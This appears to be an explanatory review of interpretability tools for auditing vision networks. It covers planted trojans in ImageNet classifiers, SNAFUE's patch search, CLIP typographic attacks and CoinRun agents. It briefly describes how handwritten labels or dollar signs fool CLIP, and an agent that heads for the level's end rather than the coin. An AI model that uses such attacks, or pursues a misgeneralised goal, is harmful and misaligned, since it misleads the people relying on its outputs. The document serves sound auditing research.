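Comparing the faulty network with a clean one removes the class's ordinary features, which caused problems for other entries. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow found that maximising a class score tended to bring out the strongest natural features and obscure the trojan. An image made to maximise the "cicada" score will mostly show insects, even if the network also labels forks as cicadas. Yun's method also used a clean network. Auditors rarely have a clean copy, and those who do could run the same photographs through both networks and look at the ones whose labels differ.

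Ordinary photographs might even have been enough to find the natural-feature trojans. If forks, which trigger one of them, are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs as among the relabelled training images, about 33 of the photographs show a fork, and the network would label about ten of those "cicada". Someone who looked through all the photographs wrongly labelled "cicada" could well notice the forks. This would not work for the smiley, which few photographs contain, so synthesis has a clearer advantage there.

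### What planted faults show about natural ones

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than natural faults, because planting one tends to create a strong link between trigger and label. The wrong label was also already known when the tools were tested, whereas an auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have 1,000 labels to check. A good score therefore shows that a tool can find a strong fault once the search has been narrowed. A poor score is more worrying, but it does not prove that a tool is useless, because the test used twelve trojans and one style of questionnaire.

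Natural-feature trojans are the most realistic kind. The network learned to associate forks with cicadas much as any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food.

### Searching for faults that nobody planted

In the same work, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to search an ordinary ResNet-18 for natural faults. They chose a source class and a wrong label, synthesised ten patches that pushed the network towards that label, and recorded the activations these patches caused just below the output. From 265,457 pieces of real photographs, they excluded any that the network already associated with the wrong label and selected the 300 that caused the most similar activations. They pasted these into 50 photographs of the source class and kept the ten pieces that worked best.

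The faults they found are easy to confirm by pasting the patch into an image and checking the network's label. Pasting a cat into an image of a photocopier makes the network label it a printer, and pasting a young child into an image of a tandem makes the network label it a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute the tricycle error to a bias in the training data, where children and tricycles often appear together. Other faults have less obvious causes. For example, orange cars push the label towards "fiddler crab".

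A purely behavioural search could have found the same patches, but pasting every piece into all 50 photographs takes more than 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes. SNAFUE needs 15,000 runs to test its 300 candidates and about 20,000 to synthesise the ten patches, plus one pass over the collection that is reused for every pair. It uses the network's internal activations to reduce the number of runs, but nobody has to interpret individual units.

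Most of the patches were weak. Casper and colleagues tried 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, and for 963 of them the best patch changed the label in at least half of the photographs. They also looked for clothing that would make the network label a photograph as a vehicle, street sign or traffic light, because a car that overlooks pedestrians is dangerous. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs.

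Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. In a Stanford lecture, Kim (2023) cited research with Adebayo and others warning that explanations produced after training may not reveal a misleading cue when nobody knows which cue to look for. Auditors are usually in this position. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed auditing AI systems among the field's open problems and judged that it was still a long way from most of its practical goals.

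### A network that reads labels

The best-known fault associated with the study of individual units is in CLIP, the model that matches images to text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the part of CLIP that processes images, using a version based on ResNet, a convolutional design (The Decoder). Some units in this part respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One responds to Spider-Man in photographs, comic drawings and written text (*Three times Distill*, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed). Unit 1330, the "finance" unit, responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$" (OpenAI, *Multimodal neurons*).

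Writing can activate the same unit as an object, so it can also change the label CLIP gives an image. Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI calls these typographic attacks, and anyone with a pen and a camera can repeat them.

It is less clear how much the study of units contributed to finding this fault. According to the contributors' notes in Goh and colleagues' paper, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. Once the team knew that CLIP used text to classify images, he proposed the attacks, and Chelsea Voss confirmed them and found examples that nobody had staged. The notes do not specify whether the first observation came from the units or from CLIP's answers. Someone testing only CLIP's behaviour would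 have found the fault quickly if they had thought to stick a label on an apple.

The finance unit does add a more specific prediction, that dollar signs will be enough. Someone who knew only that CLIP can read would probably write "piggy bank" on a note. But such predictions may hold only for strong activations. Cammarata, who labelled more than 1,500 images for the study, found that what a unit responds to sometimes changes distinctly between medium and strong activations.

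### An agent that plays CoinRun

Researchers have also looked for faults in networks that choose actions. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained a network with five convolutional layers to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to avoid buzzsaws, enemies and lava and collect a coin at the end of the level. From a single frame of 64 by 64 pixels, the network chooses an action and estimates the probability of completing the level, discounted for delay.

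Hilton and colleagues rewrote the activations of all the units in the third layer as a sum of a few features. To see what each feature detects, they displayed the patches from recorded games that activated it most, and used heat maps to see how it affected the network's estimate. They found features for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left or right, and the edges of boxes and platforms. Gradient ascent produced only clouds of colour, and neither different regularisers nor retraining on more varied graphics helped. They suspect that the network relies on small configurations of pixels that work in the game but behave unpredictably in other images. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, cites this work as evidence that methods for interpreting vision often fail on such agents.

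The heat maps explained some of the network's mistakes. In one frame, its estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because it mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because it mistook its own crouching character for a buzzsaw. The researchers found these frames by searching for results that differed from the network's estimates, which requires only its outputs. The features then showed which part of the frame was responsible. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the character's behaviour.

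To test their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights by hand so that the network would no longer detect buzzsaws, or enemies moving left. Each edit should cause collisions only with the hazard it targets. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
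| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, playing with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit strongly supports the interpretation, because it increased one kind of failure about 34-fold and did not affect the others. The other edit also caused more collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. As the last row shows, hiding the buzzsaws added 31.8 percentage points of failures, while the buzzsaw edit added 12.4, or 39% as many. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the interpretation missed and a behavioural test revealed.

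Hilton and colleagues also found that agents trained on few levels were hard to interpret. Agents trained on 100 levels completed 63% of new levels, and two researchers judged an average of 20% of their features interpretable. With 100,000 training levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. Uninterpretable features might therefore indicate that a network has memorised its training data, but testing it on new levels shows this more clearly and with less work. The judgements were also unreliable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

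Other researchers found a more serious fault in a CoinRun agent by moving the coin from its usual place at the end of the level. The agent headed for the end instead of the coin. A network can evidently contain a coin detector even if the agent's goal is not to reach the coin.

### Networks that predict the reward

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, studied networks with a simpler task in the same game: predicting the reward from two successive frames. The reward is 10 if the character has just reached the coin and 0 otherwise. Filan trained one convolutional network for 15 passes through the data and another for 40. On ordinary frames, their mean squared errors were 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always predicting the average reward.

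Gradient ascent in Fourier coordinates produced patterns that turned from pink to cyan between the frames. The network predicted an average reward of 700 for them, far above anything possible in the game. It did not predict a high reward for plain pink frames followed by plain cyan ones, so the colours alone did not explain the result. When Filan started from real frames, a blurred mass grew around the character and the coin until the image looked almost like noise.

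These pictures suggested two tests. Filan gave the networks random noise, and also edited 16 scenes in which the character reaches the coin.

| Input | Correct reward | Network trained for 15 passes | Network trained for 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Character and coin moved to the left | 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin placed above the character, which jumps up to it | 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
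| The same noise in both frames | 0 | 9.9 | 70.5 |
| Different noise in each frame | 0 | 7.3 | 40.1 |

The pictures therefore led Filan to faults that tests of the networks' behaviour could confirm. However, both tests are easy to run, and a careful tester might have tried them without seeing the pictures. The pictures also did not explain how the networks calculate the reward, which Filan acknowledges was still unclear at the end of the study.

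Filan also checked whether the networks represent the distance between the character and the coin, by fitting a weighted sum of a layer's activations to that distance. In frames where the coin was visible, the best fit had a mean squared error of 0.86, against 1.83 for always guessing the average. Filan concluded that the networks do not represent the distance well, and that these tools assume, probably wrongly, that networks store understandable features as directions.

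The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Filan trained other networks to calculate the average distance between coloured dots, and the best fit also removed only about half of the error. Those networks were not very accurate either, but the result shows that the fit can be poor even when the task requires distances. The CoinRun networks may also have learned a shortcut, such as the usual arrangement of character, coin and ground, which would explain why they failed when the coin was in the air.

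Finally, Filan tried to repair the fault by synthesising images with a high predicted reward and training a network to give them a reward of 0. Most attempts failed. One produced a network that almost always predicted a reward close to zero for noise, but it predicted only 0.03 even when the character jumped up to the coin.
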